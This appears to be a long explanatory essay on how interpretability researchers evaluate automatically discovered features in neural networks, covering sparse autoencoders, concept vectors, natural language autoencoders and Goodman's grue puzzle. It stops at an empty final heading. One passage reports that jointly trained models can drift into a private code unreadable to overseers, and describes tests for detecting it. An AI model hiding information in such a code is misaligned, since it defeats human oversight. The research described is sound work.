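# Evaluating automatically discovered features and concepts in neural networks

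## Features, concepts and the missing answer key

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights that govern each step, but nobody specifies what the numbers in between mean. Interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. In recent years much of this research has relied on automated methods, chiefly the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal numbers from a few components, called features, at a time. These methods find thousands or even millions of features, and a person or a language model then labels each one, for example "French text" or "tennis". Evaluating the features means checking whether each is a real part of how the network works, whether its label is right, and whether a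 second search would find it again.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A layer's activation is the list of numbers the layer holds while it processes an input. In a large language model the list has thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a layer's activation for a passage of text is (3, 1, 2). Each position in the list is, loosely, a neuron, so the first neuron has the value 3. A direction is another list of the same length, such as (0.6, 0, 0.8), usually scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the activation's score against this direction: 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4.

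Suppose a second passage produces (4, 5, −3). Its first neuron is more active than it was for the first passage, but its score is 0.6 × 4 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. Ranking the passages by the first neuron alone would put the second above the first, while ranking them by their score along the direction reverses that order. The direction can also be used to change the activation. Adding twice the direction to the first activation gives (4.2, 1, 3.6), whose score is 5.4, and the rest of the network then runs on the altered numbers. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of score as an approximate measure of how strongly a feature is present.

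"Neuron" is also used more strictly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word for layers where something in the design singles out the individual positions, such as a ReLU, a function that replaces each negative number with zero. In a layer without such a step, one could mix the values at different positions with a reversible linear transformation, undo the mixing in the next set of weights, and have exactly the same model. There is then no more reason to expect a single position to be meaningful than any other direction.

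### Why single neurons mislead

Even where neurons are special, many are hard to describe with a single concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle and very little else. They also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The images they generated to excite this neuron as much as possible contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all three. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make the network's wiring hard to read because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relationships.

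The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which one number stores two features. The number is +1 if only feature A is present, −1 if only B is present, and 0 if neither is. A later layer can recover A by keeping the positive part and B by keeping the negative part. This fails only when A and B occur together, because they cancel to 0 and appear to be absent. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, both occur in 0.25% of them, and the method recovers about 95% of the variation in each feature. The method depends on the features being rare and on the later layer separating the positive and negative parts. A linear reading of the same number never recovers more than half of the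 variation, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They gave small networks five artificial features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to represent them in. When the features were often present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs, and at 90% they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

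These were toy networks, and the same paper states that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not establish it. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two neurons each represent one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and there are still as many neurons as features. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a good reason to look at directions instead of neurons, but rather weak evidence that a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

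Looking at directions brings in a second assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that the score along this direction measures how much of the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version, which covers only some concepts, in the many properties that researchers can detect or change along a single direction. There is a fair amount of evidence against the strong version, which covers every concept. In one case that Shi and colleagues review, Engels and colleagues found days of the week and months laid out in circles, each of which needs two dimensions. Swapping values within those two dimensions changed the model's answers on two tasks. This case is disputed, since several ordinary one-dimensional features can also form a circle when a layer compresses them.

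The hypothesis also conflates two ideas. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate linear representation (the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions) from linear accessibility (scoring the activation against a suitable direction recovers each feature's value). The two features in one number are linearly represented but not linearly accessible. The distinction affects how many features a layer can hold. If there are m possible features and at most k occur in any one input, the number of neurons required grows roughly as k log(m/k) when any method of reading is allowed, and nearly as the square of k when every reading has to be linear. In both cases the number depends on m only logarithmically, so a layer can hold far more features than it has neurons, provided that few of them are present at once.

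None of this guarantees that a given network represents its features as directions. Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that it does, and Shi and colleagues point out that they can still return a reconstruction when that assumption is false.

### The direction and what it stands for

So far "feature" has meant a direction in some sentences and a property of the input in others, and the research literature also uses it both ways. Olah and colleagues write of features that weights connect, which must be inside the network, and also of "dog related features", which belong to dogs. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of this ambiguity and proposes resolving it with a distinction from the philosophy of mind, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also recommend this distinction in *Mechanistic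 Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, here the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The content is what the vehicle stands for, such as French text. We can call a vehicle that an automated method returns a "discovered feature", and the category it may stand for a "concept". A concept in this sense does not need a human name. Barez and colleagues allow for units of information that a network reuses across many contexts and that people have no word for.

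Finding a vehicle does not establish what it represents, and neither does correlation alone. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell's activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects, and small elements of texture. If representing something only requires carrying information about it, the cell represents all three.

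Philosophers tend to narrow the choice by asking what the rest of the system does with the signal. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) emphasises the "consumers" of a representation, the later processes that act on it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. Harding (2023) made a similar proposal in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. For example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but people use the map to find their way around the streets, so on this account it represents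 the streets and not the ink.

### Three things "real" can mean

In an invented example, a researcher runs an automated method on a language model and finds a feature that is active on contracts, statutes and court opinions, but also on the word "marmalade". In a sample of 10,000 passages, the feature is active on all 1,000 legal passages and on 40 others, all of them recipes for marmalade. People who ask whether this feature is real may have any of three claims in mind.

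In one sense, a feature represents legal text if its activity distinguishes legal passages from others, and this feature's activity does. A passage drawn at random has a 10% chance of being legal, while a passage on which the feature is active has a 96% chance. That is enough for some purposes, and Baker and colleagues treat this notion, "representation as information", as legitimate, useful and common in machine learning. But the standard is easy to meet. Yetman notes that almost everything correlates with almost everything else to some degree, and Shi and colleagues report that a broad range of properties can be read even from networks with random, untrained weights. The statistics also don't determine what the feature is for. The same counts fit a detector of legal text that makes 40 mistakes and a flawless detector of "legal text or marmalade", because information alone supplies no standard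 for what counts as a mistake.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the distinction. Information can sit in an activation without affecting anything downstream, so testing this claim means removing the feature, or adding more of it, and seeing what changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If an activation predicts refusal, that shows only that refusal can be read from that layer. If overwriting the activation causes refusal, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested, though it may not be the whole mechanism, and the intervention may not work on new kinds of prompt. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), described by Shi and colleagues, shows that a neuron can detect something yet have little effect on the model's predictions. Individual neurons detected French text in language models of several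 sizes. Removing one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

Removing the feature would also show the researcher whether its response to "marmalade" affects the model's output. If removal worsens the model's continuations of contracts but leaves the recipes unchanged, the response to "marmalade" has no effect, perhaps because a later layer cancels it, and "legal text" is the better description of the feature's content. If the recipes get worse too, the network is using one direction for two purposes.

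Even then, the third claim, that the feature marks a good category in the world, would not follow. Legal texts resemble one another in ways that support prediction. If a few contracts define their terms at the start, there is some reason to expect the next contract to do the same, but no reason to expect it of a marmalade recipe. "Legal text or marmalade" is a contrived category like "grue", a standard example in philosophy. A network might still rely on such a category if training rewarded it, and it might also represent a good category that it never uses.

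Elhage and colleagues had trouble defining a feature. Defining it as any function of the input would include "cat + car", which seemed to them a mere mixture of the features "cat" and "car". Restricting features to what people can understand would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model discovers before any chemist does. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that this was slightly circular.

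### No list to check against

In toy experiments, researchers can check whether a method has found the right features because they chose those features themselves. Shi and colleagues note that the features of a trained language model "are usually unknown", so researchers have to estimate them from the activations or the weights. Human labels help only partly. For example, researchers could use documents sorted by lawyers to measure how well a feature distinguishes legal passages, but not to find out whether the network has a unit for legal text, separate units for contracts and statutes, or a unit for something no lawyer would think to label.

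Researchers disagree about whether a correct list of a network's features is hidden or does not exist. The definition that Elhage and colleagues preferred implies a sort of answer key, at least in principle, because one could train a large enough network and see which properties get their own neuron. They were also encouraged that the same features appeared in different models. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a "One True Decomposition" to find. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is correct, and a network may likewise have several good decompositions that suit different purposes. Automated methods often return finer features when researchers allow a larger number of them, so one run might return "legal text" and another "contracts" and "court opinions". At least one of these runs is wrong if there is a single correct list, but otherwise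 both may be fine.

Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, holding that evidence picks out a set of explanations that the tests so far cannot tell apart. Similarly, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Adding new kinds of test shrinks the set, though perhaps never to a single explanation. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of a network's workings have an objective ground truth. A label can still be wrong even if no master list of features exists. If the researcher calls the invented feature "legal text" and predicts where it will be active, the 40 recipes count against the label either way.

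## How automated methods find features

Researchers have no list of a network's true features to train against, so they optimise something they can measure. One early method, from 2017, optimised how well a direction separates examples that people have labelled. Nearly all later methods optimise how closely a few features at a time can rebuild the network's activations.

### Concept activation vectors

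Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, started from a concept someone already has in mind. To find a direction for "striped" in an image classifier, a researcher collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. The researcher records the network's activations at one layer for both sets and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The linear classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to it.

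The classifier learns only to separate the two sets, so a CAV does not show that the network uses stripes for anything. To test this, the paper adds a second step, testing with CAVs (TCAV). For each photograph of a zebra, the researcher calculates whether the network's "zebra" output would rise or fall if the activation moved a tiny step along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the output would rise. If it would rise for 80 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8, regardless of the size of each change.

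Even a random set of images yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed reliably from 0.5. This filters out meaningless vectors, but a vector that passes the test can still fail to match its name, because a CAV captures whatever its examples have in common. When the researchers sorted photographs of stripes by a CAV trained on pictures of "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the training pictures.

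Researchers still use the method, and *FastCAV* (2025) presents a faster way to compute the vectors. The method's main limitation is that it can find only concepts that someone has thought of and gathered examples for.

### Clustering and matrix factorisation

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts without labelled examples of them. ACE takes a trained image classifier and a set of photographs from one class, such as police vans. It cuts each photograph into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments per image) to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It then resizes each segment, runs it through the network, and records the activation at one layer. The k-means algorithm groups the segments into clusters, choosing cluster centres to minimise the total squared distance from each activation to its nearest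 centre. Each cluster is a candidate concept. ACE removes segments that lie far from their cluster's centre, discards clusters that look unrepresentative of the class, and ranks the rest by TCAV score.

ACE's top-ranked concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they looked at. ACE's clusters also looked coherent to people, who picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. Some of this coherence presumably comes from the clean-up step, which also discards anything too rare to form a cluster, even if the network uses it.

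K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, so a segment that shows a wheel on asphalt has to count as one or the other. Matrix factorisation allows mixtures. It stacks many activations into a table A, with one activation per row, and looks for a short list of directions V and a table of coefficients U such that A ≈ UVᵀ. In other words, each activation is approximately a weighted sum of the directions. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that ACE's clustering is a special case of this problem, as are principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and the sparse autoencoder. All of them minimise the squared difference between A and UVᵀ, but under different constraints. The paper compared three of them on a layer of the image classifier ResNet50, averaging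 over ten classes:

| Method | Constraint | Relative error | Share of coefficients equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | each activation uses one direction | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| PCA | all directions at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| NMF | no negative numbers in U or V | 0.57 | 0.44 |

PCA has the lowest error, as a theorem guarantees, but it has two drawbacks for finding features. It identifies directions along which the activations vary, so it can miss a dog's head if every photograph in the set contains one. Its directions are also at right angles to each other, so it can never return more of them than the layer has dimensions and therefore cannot capture superposition. Fel and colleagues favoured NMF as a compromise, partly because earlier studies had found its results easy for people to interpret.

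Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) designed CRAFT, which also uses NMF, to fix some of ACE's problems. It uses rectangular crops, because the filler that ACE puts around irregular segments can distort the activations. It also selects images by the network's prediction rather than by their correct label, so that it includes the network's mistakes. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into parts. In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The researchers named the two most influential concepts "dirt" and "ski pants", and ski pants were common in training photographs of people shovelling snow.

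The factorisation in CRAFT minimises only reconstruction error. The paper warns that a model may not use the concepts that make sense to people, so CRAFT estimates each concept's influence on the output after the concepts have been fixed.

NMF needs non-negative activations. A ReLU guarantees these, but many layers of a language model can produce negative values. Semi-NMF, a variant, allows negative numbers in the directions while keeping the coefficients non-negative. Barez and colleagues report that Semi-NMF has matched sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but that few systematic large-scale comparisons exist.

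### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from a large number of activations at one place in a network. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B whose activations have 2,304 entries. The other difference from matrix factorisation is that an SAE learns an encoder that calculates the coefficients of each new activation in one step, instead of solving a new problem each time.

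Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as follows, where x is the activation, z is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder subtracts a learned baseline, b_pre, from the activation, takes the dot product of the result with each row of W_enc, adds an offset from b_enc, and sets negative values to zero. This gives the strength of each feature. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction, a column of W_dec, then sums the products and adds b_pre back.

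Take the activation x = (3, 1, 2) and an invented dictionary of five features, with the baseline at zero. Feature 1 has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and feature 2 has (0.8, 0.6, 0). The encoder rows can differ from the decoder directions, but suppose that here they are the same. The activation scores 3.4 against feature 1 and 3.0 against feature 2. With offsets of −0.9 and −1.5, these become 2.5 and 1.5. Suppose the other three features come out negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and z = (2.5, 1.5, 0, 0, 0). The decoder then computes

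x̂ = 2.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1.5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (2.7, 0.9, 2).

Without the offsets, the reconstruction would have been (4.44, 1.8, 2.72). This is much too large because the two directions overlap, so the shared part would count twice.

Training changes the weights and offsets to lower the average of this loss:

||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which in the example is 0.3² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.1. The second is a penalty on activity, equal to the sum of the feature strengths, here 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 and the total loss is 0.5. A larger λ produces fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

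Researchers want to limit the number of active features (L0), but as Barez and colleagues explain, training works by following slopes, and a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The sum of the features' strengths (L1) is a workable substitute with two side effects. First, an SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. The second side effect, called shrinkage, is harder to avoid. If an activation is exactly 3 times one feature's direction and λ is 1, the loss at strength z is (3 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 2.5, so the trained SAE will underestimate the feature's strength.

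SAEs also waste capacity when features stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues found that this happened to up to 90% of features without countermeasures. By initializing the weights differently and adding a loss term that trains inactive features, they cut the share to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

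Even that SAE lost a lot of information. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which uses the damage from setting the activation to zero as its baseline. Setting the activation to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

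### Changing how sparsity works

Most variants keep the decoder and change the rule that decides which features are active. Gated SAEs use one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to set its strength, so the penalty doesn't have to shrink the strength. TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest scores for each activation. The researcher sets k directly, commonly between 32 and 150.

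TopK keeps the k highest-scoring features of every activation, though some activations presumably contain more features than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead. Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains two activations, one with feature scores of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 1 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores overall, so the first activation has three active features and the second has one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that the features found in one passage don't depend on which other passages are in the batch.

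In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each feature. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it stay unchanged. With a threshold of 1, a score of 0.8 becomes 0 and 2.5 stays at 2.5. The jump at the threshold has no usable slope, so they substitute an approximate one during training, which also lets them penalise the number of active features directly. On Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated and TopK SAEs with equally few active features. Barez and colleagues caution that such gains do not reliably carry over to practical tasks.

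Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, in which the sparsity penalty produces oddly shaped categories. Suppose a layer represents punctuation along (1, 0) and commas add a component along (0, 1), so that a comma's activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both features at strength 1 to rebuild a comma, for a penalty of 2λ. If the comma feature's direction is instead (0.71, 0.71), that feature can rebuild a comma alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the comma perfectly, so the second has the lower loss, but its "punctuation" feature is active on every punctuation mark except the comma.

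This is called feature absorption, and it also occurs in real models. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that fails to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The resulting category, words starting with S except "short", looks arbitrary, and it may come from the SAE's loss rather than from the network under study.

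*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes the loss so that the SAE must rebuild the activation several times, first from a small group of features and then from larger groups that contain it. If "punctuation" is in the smallest group and "comma" is not, that group can only rebuild the activation for a comma well when "punctuation" is active. In an artificial test with known features, a standard SAE showed absorption and the Matryoshka version avoided it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption than other designs on Gemma-2-2B, but that the problem is not fully solved. The nested loss favours broad categories alongside narrow ones, whether or not the network organises its features that way.

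### Changing what the features rebuild

Other methods keep the sparse dictionary but change its input or its target. A transcoder reads the activation entering a processing block and predicts the block's output, so its features describe a step of the computation rather than a single state. In a cross-layer transcoder, features read at one layer help predict the block outputs at that layer and all later ones. A crosscoder uses one set of features to rebuild the activations of several layers or of two different models. These methods cover more of the network but can be inaccurate. Barez and colleagues cite a test on an 18-layer model in which a cross-layer transcoder replaced all the blocks it was trained to imitate. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

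End-to-end SAEs drop the reconstruction error from their training objective. According to *ScopeSAE* (2026), they instead minimise the difference between the model's original output probabilities and those it produces when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. This favours features that affect the model's behaviour. *ScopeSAE* criticises these SAEs, along with Gated and TopK SAEs, for learning from a single layer that the researcher picks in advance, and proposes a search across the whole model.

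A standard SAE treats each token's activation separately, even though a topic or tone can last for many sentences. Several recent methods address this assumption. *Priors in Time* (2025) makes it explicit by working out which statistical model of the features each loss corresponds to. For BatchTopK, the model treats feature strengths at different tokens as independent draws from the same distribution. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts from BatchTopK and learns a separate timescale for each feature.

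Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results from its interpretability team, describes a simpler approach. The researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one turn, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 (the answer is 88). The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the top feature of the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less useful for picking the right turn out of ten, with a success rate of 74%, compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE's features. Averaging loses specific words but keeps the general character of the turn, so the better choice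 of SAE depends on the purpose.

### Natural language autoencoders

Concept activation vectors start from a named concept, but the other methods so far return directions or clusters that someone still has to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of feature strengths with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, is prompted to describe an activation, which is inserted where the numbers for one token would normally go. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to produce the original activation.

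Training minimises the squared error between the original activation and the reconstruction. At each step, the verbaliser generates descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to generate descriptions that lead to a small error, and ordinary regression trains the reconstructor on the same pairs of descriptions and activations.

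This does not work without initial training, because an unmodified language model has never been given one of its own later activations in place of a token, and its first descriptions are nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, summarise passages of text by picking out the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this initial training, the NLA typically recovered 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, where 0 is the score for guessing the average activation every time and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

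Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs in the study. So imitating summaries from a model that had access to the text but not the activation was enough to reach roughly half of the final score. The verbaliser also kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings, and the paper acknowledges that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

The warm start and a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, keep the descriptions readable. Such penalties are a standard way to stop a model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself during reinforcement learning. Reconstruction error alone would not be enough, because two models trained together can develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction continued to improve. The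 researchers looked for such a code in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing still got steadily worse during training, and the descriptions contain some false details.

NLAs also require a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. Describing each activation then takes hundreds of tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to read every token of a long conversation. An NLA describes one activation at a time rather than returning a dictionary, so it provides no fixed unit to remove from the network or look for in a second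 run.

### What the objectives leave out

Korznikov and colleagues state the premise behind SAEs: if training achieves both good reconstruction and sparsity, the learned directions should match the model's true features. This is an assumption about the activations, and no term in the loss measures whether it holds. Barez and colleagues find some support for it in older work on sparse dictionaries, provided that activations are sums of a few directions. But an SAE can also meet both goals without finding the model's true features. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, and that this maximally sparse solution would be "completely structure-less".

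The loss also doesn't measure whether a category is a natural one. Suppose the invented feature is active on legal text and on marmalade recipes, and each recipe's activation has a component of size 1 along the feature's direction that no other feature covers. If the feature is inactive on the recipes, the missing component adds 1 to the loss. If it is active at strength 1 and λ is 0.1, the penalty adds only 0.1. Training therefore favours "legal text or marmalade" over "legal text". That might accurately describe a network that uses the direction for both purposes, but the loss would be the same if later layers ignored the component in the recipes.

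An end-to-end SAE would treat these two cases differently, because its loss depends on the model's output. However, a contrived feature that preserved the output would still do just as well as a natural one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers cannot directly check what an activation encodes, so they count an NLA's description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. A false statement can pass this test if it helps the reconstructor, for instance by naming the wrong king from the right dynasty. Barez and colleagues recommend presenting an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, not as the true features.

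## What makes a category natural rather than gerrymandered

"Legal text" seems a better category than "legal text or marmalade", but it is hard to say why without assuming the answer. Plato compared giving a good definition to cutting things at their natural joints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives modern examples of the contrast, such as "electrically charged" and "electrically charged and not part of a fish". In this debate, the opposite of "natural" is "arbitrary" or, in David Lewis's word, "gerrymandered", rather than "artificial". Most philosophers who use the distinction think it is objective and would hold even if no intelligent life had ever existed. Others think it reflects only what people care about.

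### The new riddle of induction

The modern debate grew out of a puzzle in Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983, first published in 1955) about what makes a predicate projectible. A predicate is projectible if its observed instances give reason to expect it of unobserved cases. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to expect the next piece to do so, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to expect the same of the man beside him.

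To show how hard this is, Goodman invented the predicate "grue". Choose a future time t, such as the start of the year 3000. An object is grue if either

- someone observes it before t and it is green, or
- nobody observes it before t and it is blue.

An emerald examined today is grue if it is green, and one first dug up in 3001 is grue if it is blue, so a stone doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

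Suppose jewellers have examined 1,000 emeralds so far and all were green. All 1,000 were also grue, because each was green and observed before t. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore each have 1,000 supporting instances and no counterexamples. But the first implies that any emerald not observed before t is green, while the second implies that it is blue.

More emeralds won't help as long as they arrive before t. Gómez Sánchez, in *Naturalness by Law*, makes the point with probabilities. If E is the evidence so far, Bayes's theorem gives

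P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = [P(E | all green) / P(E | all grue)] × [P(all green) / P(all grue)].

Both hypotheses make the evidence about equally probable, so the first ratio on the right is about 1 and the odds stay about the same. Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of green still has those odds after seeing a million green emeralds, so any preference for green must come from something other than the emeralds.

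The obvious complaint is that "grue" is a contrived word, which mentions a date and joins two unrelated conditions with "or". Goodman's reply uses a partner predicate, "bleen". An object is bleen if someone observes it before t and it is blue, or if nobody observes it before t and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define our words as follows:

- An object is green if someone observes it before t and it is grue, or nobody observes it before t and it is bleen.
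- An object is blue if someone observes it before t and it is bleen, or nobody observes it before t and it is grue.

For these people, "green" is the word whose definition includes a date and joins two conditions. The definitions have the same form whichever pair of colour words we start with, so the complaint works only if we have already decided that green and blue are the basic colours.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that one can make any theory look simple by inventing a symbol Ξ that turns the whole theory into the single hypothesis Ξ = 0. For a theory with two laws, A = 0 and B = 0, Ξ can be defined as A² + B², which is zero only when both laws hold. A theory full of special exceptions can also be written this way, so counting hypotheses does not show which theory is simpler.

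This problem differs from David Hume's older one, which was why the past should be any guide to the future. Hume answered that repeated experience creates habits of expectation. Goodman had some sympathy for this, and thought that rules of induction, like rules of deduction, are justified by agreeing with the inferences people accept. But Hume had not said which repetitions create the habits, and not all of them do. Goodman wrote, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." For example, every word of a lecture so far has come before its final sentence, but nobody expects this to hold of all the words still to come.

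### Track records and the sense of similarity

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better entrenched. On this theory, a hypothesis is projectible if it has some positive instances, no negative ones and some undecided cases, and if every conflicting hypothesis that also meets these conditions is overridden by one with better entrenched predicates. "All emeralds are green" therefore overrides "all emeralds are grue".

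This does break the symmetry, because swapping the definitions of "green" and "grue" doesn't swap their histories. But it also makes the difference between good and bad predictions depend on us. Goodman accepted this, tracing the validity of induction to "our use of language". Gómez Sánchez finds the consequence strange. If we met beings who had always classified things as grue and bleen and who expected blue emeralds after the year 3000, we would have to praise their inferences without feeling any pressure to reconsider our own. Past success does not favour our categories either, since "grue" would have had the same successes if people had used it.

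Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, looked for the difference in biology. He began by linking grue to Carl Hempel's raven puzzle. A black raven supports "all ravens are black". This sentence is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is an instance of the second sentence, should also support the first. Quine's diagnosis was that "raven" and "black" are projectible but "non-raven" and "non-black" are not. He held that similarity marks out the projectible predicates. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds of which only one is green, and people have an innate flair for noticing such kinds.

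In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that natural selection produced our sense of similarity, to the extent that this sense makes our simplest predictions succeed. The sense changes as a person grows up, and theoretical science eventually replaces it with its own standards. For example, zoologists group whales with mammals even though whales look like fish.

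Unlike entrenchment, this explains how a child can learn a word from a few examples. It does less to solve the riddle, because natural selection has acted only on cases from before t. Creatures born expecting emeralds to be grue would have fared as well as our ancestors did.

Defining kinds in terms of similarity is also technically difficult. If we define the red things as everything that resembles a red pepper more than an orange does, a yellow pepper probably counts as red, since overall similarity includes shape and texture as well as colour. Rudolf Carnap tried defining a natural class as a largest possible group whose members are all similar to one another. Everything that has at least two of the properties red, round and wooden would form such a group, because any two members share a property, but no property is common to all of them. For example, a red rubber ball and a red wooden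 chair are both red, the chair and an unpainted wooden wheel are both wooden, and the wheel and the ball are both round. Goodman called this problem the difficulty of imperfect community.

### Natural properties

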